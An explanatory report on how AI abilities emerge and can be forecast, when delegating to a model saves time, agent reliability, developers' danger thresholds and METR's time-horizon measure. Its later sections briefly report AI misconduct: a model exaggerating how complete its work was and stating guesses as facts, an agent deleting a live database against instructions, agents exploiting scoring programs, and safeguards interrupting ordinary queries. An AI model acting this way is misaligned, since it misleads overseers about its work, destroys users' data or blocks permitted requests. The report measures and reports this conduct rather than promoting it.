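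Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside such a network as it learns modular addition. After memorising its training sums, the network gradually builds a general method, which represents numbers as angles and adds them by rotation. Weight decay, which shrinks parameters during training, then removes the memorised answers. Accuracy on new sums rises sharply only in this last phase, when the general method is already in place, but measures of the method's role in the network improve steadily before that. The ability to solve new sums did arrive suddenly, but the test score did not show the slow progress that made it possible.

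It is less clear how often grokking happens in language models, which see most of their training text only once. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The loss on different groups of training examples levelled off at different times, and performance on related test questions improved later, with a longer delay for harder material. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* objects that Li and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, so pretraining alone may not explain the delays.

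That study, by Muckatira and colleagues, did not use fine-tuning. It compared grammar questions whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text with questions whose key phrase had not. In five areas of grammar, small models reached 80% accuracy on the familiar phrases before the new ones. The researchers had selected areas where they could measure a delay, so the result shows that such delays occur but not how common they are.

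### Consequences for the dispute

These findings suggest that a continuous score will not turn every jump into a smooth curve. Worst-token loss and the probability of the right token are both continuous, yet the first still shows separate clusters and the second still rises abruptly. This does not refute Schaeffer and colleagues, who had allowed that some abilities might be truly emergent.

The findings cast equal doubt on the idea that an ability appears at a particular model size. If larger models learn a pattern earlier on average and all runs stop after the same number of steps, more of the larger models will have learned it by the end. A small model that seems to lack an ability may just need more training. This explanation fits less well with the failures in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, who trained their models until they had mastered the training data. But grokking shows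 that a model may begin to succeed even after that point.

This evidence does not settle what happened in GPT-3. Each of its scores on three-digit addition comes from a single model, and a second model of the same size might have scored differently. The 13-billion-parameter model's score of 8% also does not look like a clear failure or a clear success, so the division into two separate groups may not apply here.

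The best evidence of random, abrupt learning comes from models with fewer than a billion parameters and tasks such as copying a string. Baherwani and colleagues say it is an open question whether larger models acquire more sophisticated abilities in the same way. Nobody has published results from hundreds of repeated training runs of a frontier model, and the cost makes such an experiment unlikely.

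Researchers have repeated a few training runs of intermediate-sized models. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their seeds, to learn how large a difference in scores must be to be meaningful. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model had average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. *PolyPythias* also found training largely stable, with some exceptions.

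An average score can be stable even when one ability is not, since a jump from 0% to 50% on one task in 100 raises the average by only half a point. Three seeds are also too few to reveal clusters reliably. If 90% of runs learn a task, there is a 73% chance that three runs will all have the same outcome, and even if half of them learn it, the chance is 25%.

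## Can a new ability be predicted before it appears?

Nobody can forecast a model's abilities exactly, because two training runs of the same design can turn out differently. But for some known tasks, researchers have predicted a large model's score to within a few percentage points using models trained with a thousandth of its compute. Such forecasts fail on many other tasks, and no method predicts an ability that nobody has thought to test.

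Strictly, a prediction is a forecast, with a stated error, made before anyone tests the larger model. Most studies meet a weaker standard, in which researchers fit a formula without using the results of a larger model that already exists, then check how closely the formula matches those results. This test is fair only if they do not try many formulas and report the best one.

The likely error also depends on what is being forecast. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes targets ranging from whether a system will handle one request to where the whole field will be in several years. For a single new model, loss is the easiest to forecast, followed by the average score over many tasks, then the score on one task. The average is easier to forecast than a single score because errors on individual tasks partly cancel. If forecasts for 25 tasks are each off by about 10 points, and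 the errors are independent, the forecast of their average will be off by about 2. To predict a specific new ability, a developer needs the score on one task, which is the hardest of the three to forecast.

### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

The best-known advance forecast of a task score is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Besides forecasting the model's loss, the company registered predictions for HumanEval, the set of Python problems, before training ended. It based them on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and used the formula

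−average of ln(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

where the pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem, C is compute, and α and k are fitted constants. Averaging logarithms gives extra weight to problems that a model rarely solves. If a model solves one problem in 90% of attempts and another in 10%, its ordinary average is 50%, but the average logarithm corresponds to a pass rate of 30%. The forecast was therefore not for the HumanEval score that companies usually publish.

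OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. A graph for the third-easiest group shows a very accurate forecast, though OpenAI did not report a numerical error. Forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. The formula works only if every model used to fit it solves every problem at least once. It therefore could not cover problems that the small models never solved, where a new ability would show.

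OpenAI also gave an example of an ability that was still hard to predict. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was a good decision given the odds, even if it turned out badly. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse at this task. GPT-4 reversed the trend, whereas a forecast based on the earlier results would have predicted a further decline.

### From compute to loss to a score

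Many forecasters now work in two stages. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) describes one version. The researchers trained a "ladder" of small models that varied in size and amount of training data. They fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss on the task itself from its number of parameters and training tokens, then fitted a curve that converts this loss into accuracy. To forecast a larger model's accuracy, they predicted its loss with the formula and converted the result with the curve. They did this for two models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. The ladder took 1% of the compute of those two models. Forecasts were worse for tasks on which scores fluctuated more between checkpoints.

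The weak point is the conversion from loss to accuracy. Suppose that on a test with four options, accuracy follows

accuracy = 25% + 75% / (1 + e^(10(L − 1)))

where L is the loss on the task. If a forecaster expects a loss of 1.5 and the true figure is 1.4, the forecast accuracy is wrong by less than one point. If the forecaster expects 1.0 and the true figure is 0.9, it is wrong by 17 points. And if every model in the ladder has a loss above 1.4, they all score between 25% and 26%, which gives almost no information about where the rise will begin.

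Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, counted how often the relation between loss and task scores is regular enough to extrapolate. They checked whether scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Scores did so on 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and fell, fluctuated heavily, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

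Small changes to an experiment could also change the result. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, gave an irregular curve in one study and a regular one in another, though the two studies differed in details such as the number of answer options. Measuring loss on different text could reverse which of two training datasets seemed better for a task.

The 39% figure measures how well one family of formulas fits, not the share of tasks that can be forecast, since a task on which scores rise sharply may still follow a regular S-curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) therefore drops the fixed formula and trains a neural network to forecast accuracy from earlier scores and from the losses on individual tokens. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for an S-shaped formula. But in their later work on small models, Lourie and colleagues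 found that even with thorough tuning, small errors compound when researchers extend the loss curve to larger scales.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

A model can assign more probability to the correct option and still get a multiple-choice question wrong, because its score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) traces how this disrupts forecasts. In the invented example below, a question has three options, and the remaining probability goes to other tokens.

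| Model | Right option | Wrong option A | Wrong option B | Right option's share of the three | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 50% | Right |
| Large, version 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 67% | Right |
| Large, version 2 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 44% | Right |
| Large, version 3 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 44% | Wrong |

A forecaster might correctly predict that the right option's probability will double to 0.40. That forecast fits all three versions of the large model, including the one that gets the question wrong. Averaging over many questions does not solve the problem. The wrong options' probabilities average 0.25 in both versions 2 and 3, yet a model that behaved like version 2 on every question would score 100% and one that behaved like version 3 would score 0%.

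Schaeffer and colleagues tested five model families on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the models' results and their training compute. On one science test, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions when they used the probability of the right option among all possible tokens, but for only about 40% when they used its share of the probability among the listed options. Converting these shares into right and wrong answers weakened the correlation further. The Brier score, which gives partial credit, did not restore it, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

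A better forecast would predict the probability of every wrong option on every question. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, which gives some hope that such a forecast is possible. But for a given probability of the right option, the probabilities of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

### Measuring an ability while it is still close to zero

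When small models score zero, there is no trend to extend. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, get around this by taking many more samples. Their method, PassUntil, has a model answer the same question until it has succeeded r times, and estimates its success rate as r/K, where K is the number of attempts. They set r at 1 or 2 and stopped after about 100,000 attempts. Under some simplifying assumptions, the success rate should then follow

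success rate = e^(−cN^(−α))

for a model with N parameters and fitted constants c and α. Suppose a model with 100 million parameters succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and one with a billion succeeds once in 100. An ordinary test of 50 questions would probably give both of them zero or close to it. The formula forecasts 10% for a model with 10 billion parameters and 32% for one with 100 billion.

Hu and colleagues used the results of models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast those of a model with 2.4 billion. They fitted the results for each question separately, partly using the models' loss on its correct answer.

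| Task | Forecast success rate | Actual success rate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first model series | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.402% | 4.279% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning about dates | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Naming a film from emoji | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The 0.05% error highlighted in the paper's abstract is the lowest of the four. The target model was also close in size to the models used in the fit. It had 1.6 times the parameters of the largest and, because training data grew in proportion, about 2.6 times the compute. The method does not work for multiple-choice tests, where guessing hides small improvements. On five of eight tasks with deliberately unnatural patterns, success rose faster than the formula allows. Hu and colleagues could fit a different curve to these results afterwards, but did not predict them.

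Fine-tuning offers another way to get a signal from weak models. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that a model fine-tuned on a task starts to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss, and so earlier, than one that only sees a few examples in its prompt. More fine-tuning data brings this point forward further. They therefore fine-tuned weak models on different amounts of data and fitted

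E(D) = k(ln D)^α + C

where E is the loss at which scores begin to rise, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are constants. To forecast when the ability will appear without fine-tuning, they set D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

Snell and colleagues fitted this law to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and compared the forecasts with results from models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the forecast threshold was within 0.1 of the true loss. A difference of 0.1 can represent a lot of compute, since under the simplest scaling law, reducing loss from 2.0 to 1.9 takes about 2.8 times as much. Many of the errors, however, were well below 0.1.

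Snell and colleagues also tested how early their forecast would have worked by leaving out the more advanced checkpoints. For MMLU, the model in which the ability first appeared had used 4.3 times as much compute as the best model in the fit. The ratio was 3.9 for the school mathematics test GSM8K, 2.3 for a grammar test and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA. The method forecasts when scores will start to rise, not how high they will go. On APPS, a hard programming benchmark, the largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of the problems. Snell and colleagues estimated that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they could not check this forecast.

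The newest approach makes the test easier instead of changing the model. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues give small models part of a worked solution, for example one with some of the words hidden. They measure scores at many levels of help and fit a single formula in which both help and compute raise the score. Suppose that, in this formula, removing half a solution lowers a model's score as much as cutting its compute a hundredfold. If a small model scores 20% with half the solution, a model with a hundred times the compute should then score 20% with no help.

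Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this on GSM8K with Delphi, a series of open models trained with between 3 × 10^18 and 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP). Scores stayed near zero up to about 10^22 FLOP without hints, but when half the words of the solution were visible, every model from 9 × 10^18 FLOP upwards scored above 7%. They forecast the largest model's score of 25.9% to within 3 points, using only models trained with up to 10^20 FLOP and mixing in the predictions of a stronger model that had the solution. A standard scaling law's forecast was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3.

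These are large improvements, but the larger models already existed. The method also needs worked solutions, which may not exist for an ability beyond human experts. The main results leave out model families in which every model scored zero without hints. Those cases would help show how often the method predicts an ability that does not appear.

### Forecasts within one training run

A developer who has already started a large training run can use its early checkpoints to forecast later performance. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) give each checkpoint an expert's solution and record how well the model predicts each token. One score is the share of tokens for which the expert's choice is among the model's top five, with more weight on rare tokens. They calculate 80 such scores and pick the one that extrapolates best within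 the early checkpoints.

Researchers fitted curves to proxy scores from the first 80,000 training steps of a 7-billion-parameter model and used them to estimate its accuracy at step 1.4 million, about 18 times further on. The typical error over ten benchmarks was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a curve based on general loss and 5.5 for one based on compute. The proxy scores gave the closest estimate on five of the ten benchmarks, but on one science test their estimate was off by 6.9 points, while the compute curve's was almost exact. All ten benchmarks were fairly simple multiple-choice tests, and all the checkpoints came from a single run.

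In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Gunner Levi Howe forecast when an ability would appear. He trained 30 two-layer models, differing only in their seeds, on an artificial language and watched for induction, the ability to continue repeated sequences. It appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Induction relies on an attention head that attends to the previous token, and this head formed a median of 975 steps earlier, or about 15% of the run. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning, so it mostly detected the change as it happened.

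Howe then tested the rule on new runs without changing it. Induction appeared within the forecast 300-step window in 10 of 10 runs of a wider model and 9 of 10 runs with a different language. The fixed delay failed when he changed the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the delay. He replaced the rule with a proportional one, which puts induction at about 1.19 times the step of the warning, with a range of 1.11 to 1.36. After a warning at step 5,000, for example, induction would be expected at about step 5,950. This rule held in all 5 new runs.

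He also trained models that could not learn induction, to count false alarms. The original language produced none. In another language, where looking at the previous token was useful for a different reason, all ten such models triggered the warning. These false alarms disappeared when he also required an early improvement in the model's behaviour.

This test of a forecast is unusually careful, but it covers only one ability in very small models. Researchers already knew which component comes before induction, but they know of no such precursor for most abilities that worry developers. A company that trains one frontier model also has no similar runs to use for calibrating the warning.

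### Upper bounds from released models

Outsiders rarely have a developer's checkpoints, but they can use public test results. Zhang and colleagues collected scores on six benchmarks for about 5,000 models and tested about 2,000 more. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that 98% of post-trained models do not exceed. At 10^24 FLOP, for example, that score is 54% on the hardest problems of a mathematics benchmark and 83% on an instruction-following test.

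Zhang and colleagues checked the method by fitting bounds to models from one period and applying them to models from the next. If a bound is right, 98% of the newer models should score at or below it. The actual share differed from 98% by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a bound that ignored compute. These figures measure how many models exceed the bound, not how far a forecast score is from the true one. The researchers compared only models within the range of compute that both periods shared, so the check shows how well the bounds hold over time, not whether they extend to larger models.

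The bounds were stable on four benchmarks covering knowledge and several kinds of reasoning. In mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the old bound without using more pretraining compute, because developers had improved the methods they used after pretraining. A forecast based on pretraining compute alone would have been too low there.

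## When an ability becomes useful

The usefulness threshold for a task is the level of performance above which using a model is better than not using it, after accounting for all the drawbacks. It depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and how quickly the user can spot one. A developer who correctly forecasts that a new model will score 54% on a mathematics test still needs to know this threshold to judge whether anyone should use the model for mathematics.

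A model can meet the standards that researchers usually apply without being useful. A model that reliably scores 30% on a four-option test beats chance, but it is wrong too often for most people to want its advice. The average person cannot translate a contract into Finnish, so a model could outperform the average person and still produce a worthless translation. Even a model that matches an expert may not be worth using if the expert needs as long to check its answer as to write one. Conversely, a programmer may gladly use a model that programs worse than she does if she can quickly see whether its suggestion works.

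Replacing a worker is a much higher standard, because a job consists of many tasks and somebody has to decide which of them to do. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners, Anthropic reports asking 18 people about the model's strengths and limits. Only one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Yet technical staff estimated that it made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI.

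### The break-even rule

Suppose a person needs T minutes to do a task alone. Briefing the model takes b minutes and checking its result takes c. The result is acceptable with probability p, and otherwise the person does the task from scratch. The expected time with the model is

b + c + (1 − p)T

which is less than T when

p > (b + c)/T

If a task takes a person 60 minutes, and briefing the model and checking its work take 15 minutes in total, delegation saves time on average when the model succeeds more than 25% of the time. If briefing and checking take 45 minutes, the model has to succeed more than 75% of the time. A model that succeeds 80% of the time would save an average of 33 minutes per task in the first case and 3 minutes in the second.

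The threshold therefore depends on the user and the task as well as the model. If briefing the model and checking its work take 30 minutes, a specialist who could do the work in 40 minutes needs a success rate of 75%, while a beginner who would take two hours needs only 25%, though the beginner may be worse at checking.

Even with a perfect model, people must spend time briefing it and checking its work. A 60-minute task can be done at most four times as fast if this takes 15 minutes, and at most 1.33 times as fast if it takes 45. Lijo (2026) derives this limit in *Counting the Bandages*, also counting any time the worker spends waiting, and calculates that review alone limits the speedup from GPT-5 to 3.6 times on GDPval, a set of professional tasks covered below.

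### Missed errors, price and further attempts

Checking does not catch everything. Lijo imagines two analysts who use the same model to draft a brief that takes 90 minutes to write by hand. One finds two wrong figures, corrects them and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six minutes. The second analyst has saved more time only if nobody later has to deal with the wrong figures.

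To weigh the time saved against the extra errors, he divides the minutes saved per task by the number of extra errors per task. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three more errors per hundred tasks, the result is 18/0.03, or 600 minutes per extra error. The tool is worth using if a missed error takes less than ten hours to fix.

He also works out how much checking is worthwhile. Let k be the average time it takes to find an error that is there, R the time to repair it, and D the cost of missing it, all in minutes. In his model, checking pays only if the share of drafts with an error exceeds

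k/(D − R)

With k = 5, R = 10 and D = 600, that is about 0.85%. Someone must first check 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that a model's error rate is below this and that its drafts therefore need no checking.

As long as checking is still worthwhile, a better model makes the work faster but not more accurate. The worker checks less because the model makes fewer errors, so the same share of errors remains in the finished work. Workers who trust the model too much do worse. In the example, if the model's true error rate is above 8.5%, a worker who believes errors are ten times rarer than they are appears to save about 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 minutes once the missed errors are counted.

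These results assume that workers decide how much to check by weighing the benefits of checking against its drawbacks. Lijo tested part of the theory on an AI reviewer, which gives only indirect evidence about people. When he told the reviewer that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief, out of nine, and missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

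The price of the model raises the threshold too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, an agent that reads two million tokens and writes 100,000 would cost $20, the same as 20 minutes of a person's time at $60 an hour. This raises the threshold for the task with the 15-minute overhead from 25% to 58%. With the 45-minute overhead, no success rate would be high enough. Other drawbacks are harder to convert into minutes. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* mentions safeguards that interrupted roughly 5% of ordinary queries to Fable 5, and a requirement that Anthropic keep users' data for 30 days.

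Allowing more attempts can lower the success rate needed to save time. Suppose briefing takes 5 minutes, each check takes 10, and the user retries until an attempt is acceptable. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the expected time is 5 + 10/p minutes. For the 60-minute task, this saves time when p exceeds 10/55, or about 18%, compared with 25% for a single attempt. But failures tend to repeat. If a model always succeeds at half of a user's tasks and always fails at the other half, retrying doesn't help.

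### Where the simple rule fails

Many failed drafts need only some repair, but the rule counts them as worthless. If repair takes 20 minutes, the expected time is b + c + 20(1 − p). For the task with 45 minutes of briefing and checking, the threshold drops from 75% to 25%. If briefing and checking take 15 minutes, the user saves time even when every draft needs repair.

It also assumes that the person could do the task properly alone. For someone who cannot program, T has no sensible value, and a model that writes a working program one time in ten may still be useful. A careful professional, on the other hand, may do better work than the model and have no time to check the model's output. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) formalizes the choice to delegate and shows that delegating without checking can lower the chance of success when the model is less reliable than the worker.

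Finally, a single value of p or T hides differences between tasks. In one of Lijo's examples, assistance makes the typical task about 10% slower but reduces total working hours by about 10%, because it saves the most time on long tasks. Waiting also matters little when an agent works overnight or while its user does something else.

### Why gradual gains can cross the threshold suddenly

An agent might take 100 steps to complete a 60-minute task in which one wrong step ruins the result. If each step succeeds independently with probability s, the whole task succeeds with probability s^100, as in exact-match scoring. The agent therefore completes the task 37% of the time at 99% reliability per step and 90% of the time at 99.9%. The table shows the average number of minutes saved.

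| Reliability per step | Whole task succeeds | Saving if briefing and checking take 15 minutes | Saving if they take 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 13% | −7 | −37 |
| 99% | 37% | 7 | −23 |
| 99.5% | 61% | 21 | −9 |
| 99.75% | 78% | 32 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 39 | 9 |

If each row were a new release, a user who needs 45 minutes to brief the model and check its work would reject the first three models and adopt the fourth, even though the fourth's reliability per step is only a quarter of a percentage point higher than the third's. A colleague who can check the same work faster would have switched two releases earlier.

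Real agents can often recover from a wrong step. If an agent gets 99% of steps right and corrects nine out of ten of its errors, its effective reliability is 99.9% per step. Its success rate on a 100-step task then rises from 37% to 90%, even though its first attempts at each step are no better.

Automatic tests have a similar effect. If the task is divided into ten parts of ten steps, with a test after each part, and each step succeeds 99% of the time, then each part succeeds 90% of the time. An agent that can redo each failed part once completes the whole task 91% of the time, and one that can redo each part twice completes it 99% of the time. These figures assume that the tests catch every error and that a retry does not repeat the earlier mistake. Real tests miss errors, and retrying cannot restore data that the agent has deleted.

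### O'Bryant's staircase

In *2x, not 10x*, the software engineer O'Bryant (July 2026) used this idea to explain why programmers had taken up language models so quickly that year. He thinks models had become reliable enough to run in automated feedback loops. A programmer can ask a model to add a button, click it, and continue until the button works. This requires the model to make progress with each attempt and to judge correctly whether a person would accept the result.

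He expects later improvements to matter much less. He compares this to climbing stairs, where a person has to be tall enough to manage one step at a time but gains little from being able to take three. He estimates that the models perhaps double productivity and doubts that better models alone will increase it tenfold, though he expects further gains as the industry adapts its tools. In his experience, models still could not judge whether code was easy to maintain or whether documentation contained the right information. A working program used to mean that a task was 80% done, but now it means about 20%. He says all of this is based on his own observations.

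For a single task, the table supports him. With 15 minutes of briefing and checking, raising the success rate from 37% to 90% saves another 32 minutes, while going from 90% to 100% saves only 6. But users can also give a better model longer tasks. If the success rate per step improves from 99.9% to 99.99%, the success rate on a 100-step task rises from 90% to 99%, and on a 1,000-step task from 37% to 90%. So a gain that hardly matters for the tasks people already delegate can make much longer tasks worth delegating.

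Reports from the following months are mixed. Some of the weaknesses he described persisted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the model often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how complete its work was and failed to verify important claims. But Claude Opus 5.5 made Simon Willison's strategy game entertaining that autumn, which suggests progress on a question of taste that no automatic test can settle. In November Anthropic wrote that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 had helped its engineers with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. That would be a new use, not just a faster version of an old one, but Anthropic benefits from the claim and its announcement gives no measurements to support it.

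The most systematic evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This counts somewhat against O'Bryant's prediction that further improvements will matter little, although much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, where he would expect models to do well. His explanation of why models became useful looks stronger than his prediction.

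In *Real AI inflection points alter system architecture*, O'Shei (2026) suggests that a practical sign that a model has passed such a threshold is that developers can remove the safeguards they built around its errors. He recommends asking which failures have stopped happening instead of how much demonstrations have improved.

### Measuring the reliability of agents

An agent's average success rate is not enough to predict whether it will be dependable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA and on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service in which agents change bookings and issue refunds. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, made tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were in their results.

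They measure the consistency of outcomes with

average of (2p − 1)²

where p is the agent's success rate on one task and the average runs over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds at half the tasks and always fails at the rest scores 1. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but users can learn which tasks to give the consistent agent. High consistency is no virtue by itself, since an agent that always fails also scores 1.

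For a business that needs an agent to work every time, the relevant figure is the chance that several attempts all succeed. If each of five independent attempts has a 90% chance of success, all five will succeed only about 59% of the time, although at least one almost certainly will.

Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy had risen much more. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA. Consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models coped well with faulty tools, but many were still sensitive to harmless changes in the wording of a request. The researchers used only two benchmarks and one harness for each, so results could differ with other tasks or harnesses.

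Calibration had clearly improved. A well-calibrated agent that reports 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time. Such an agent may still be unable to tell its successes from its failures, since one that succeeds at 80% of tasks would be well calibrated if it reported 80% confidence every time. On GAIA, the agents had not become noticeably better at telling successes from failures, and some of the newest models were worse at it.

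Whether an agent can tell its likely successes from its likely failures can decide whether it is worth using. Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes, briefing an agent takes 5, and checking its result takes 40. If the agent succeeds 60% of the time and the person redoes the failures, delegation takes 69 minutes on average, which is longer than doing the task alone. Now suppose the agent is confident about half of its results, of which 95% are right, and unsure about the other half, of which 25% are right. If the person checks only the confident results, and redoes the unsure ones and any that fail the check, delegation takes 56.5 minutes on average.

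Averages also hide the worst cases. Rabanser and colleagues cite an incident in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to. They leave violations of safety rules out of their overall score so that good results elsewhere cannot offset a rare disaster. On τ-bench, the newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and the most common violations were wrong charges or refunds. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, also notes that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic, and it recommends examining everything an agent does, not only its final result. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a good assistant for someone who reviews its work but still be unfit to run unattended.

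### Thresholds for danger

A model's usefulness depends mainly on how often it succeeds for an ordinary user, but it can be dangerous even if it rarely succeeds for a determined one. The break-even rule explains why. If an attempt to break into a computer system costs $10 and success is worth $100,000 to the intruder, attempts are profitable at any success rate above one in 10,000, as long as the failures do not expose the intruder.

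Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the abilities that would call for stronger precautions. Under its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic judges some tests by the model's best result instead of its typical one. Few companies would choose an office assistant this way, because they need good results most of the time. In automated biology tests of Mythos Preview, Anthropic took the highest score among several versions saved during training. In another trial, ten biologists used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack. A single plan would have counted as a notable result if graders had judged it credible, substantially improved by the model and distinguishable from what earlier models could produce, but none qualified.

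Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research works differently, because it concerns sustained performance. The company worries about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and wants the threshold to trigger before that loop becomes extreme. As the September *System Card* words it, a model crosses the threshold if it meets either of two criteria:

- It could fully replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
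- The pace of AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI research. Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling that it can attribute to AI.

A model can be very useful without meeting either criterion. Anthropic argued in April that the fourfold productivity gain its staff reported did not double the pace of progress, because researchers also need computing power to test ideas and extra effort brings diminishing returns. It estimated that doubling the pace would take a gain roughly ten times larger. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, then on those figures a fourfold gain speeds up progress by only about 30%.

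For the replacement criterion, Anthropic relies mostly on its experience using the models, since recent ones have surpassed the best human results on many of its older research tests. Its staff judged in September that Mythos 5.1 was not close to replacing them, especially the senior staff. In a newer test, CoBench, a model is given the company's code, logs and messages as they stood on some past date, and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower.

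Outsiders are less sure that Anthropic's models are still below the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. When Anthropic again decided in November that its newest model was below the threshold, Mowshowitz objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that METR had just estimated an acceleration of about 1.9 times.

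The estimate is too uncertain to settle the matter. Lorica reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled overall, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace, just under Anthropic's mark. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check much of the reasoning.

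## Task length as a measure of ability

A user who can hand over a day's work at once has to brief the model and check its results much less often than one who hands over ten minutes' worth. METR has therefore tried to measure how long a task a model can complete. It defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. Researchers can use this measure to compare models released years apart on one graph, and several well-known forecasts of much more powerful AI rely on that graph.

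### How METR calculates a horizon

The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has a clear result that a program can check. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If three people succeed in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the task counts as 60 minutes long, while an ordinary average would give 70. Some tasks have no reliable times, so METR uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while testing the task.

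Next, METR chooses a harness for the model on a small separate set of tasks and runs the resulting agent six times on every task in the main set. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited the scoring program and rescore those runs. An agent that passes four of its six runs on the 60-minute task has a 67% success rate on that task.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of task length:

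success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−β log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the formula gives 50%. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives the average β on the original tasks as roughly 0.6, which means that each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. Suppose the runs of some model fit best with h = 4 hours and β = 0.6. The curve then gives these success rates:

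| Length of task for a person | Model's success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

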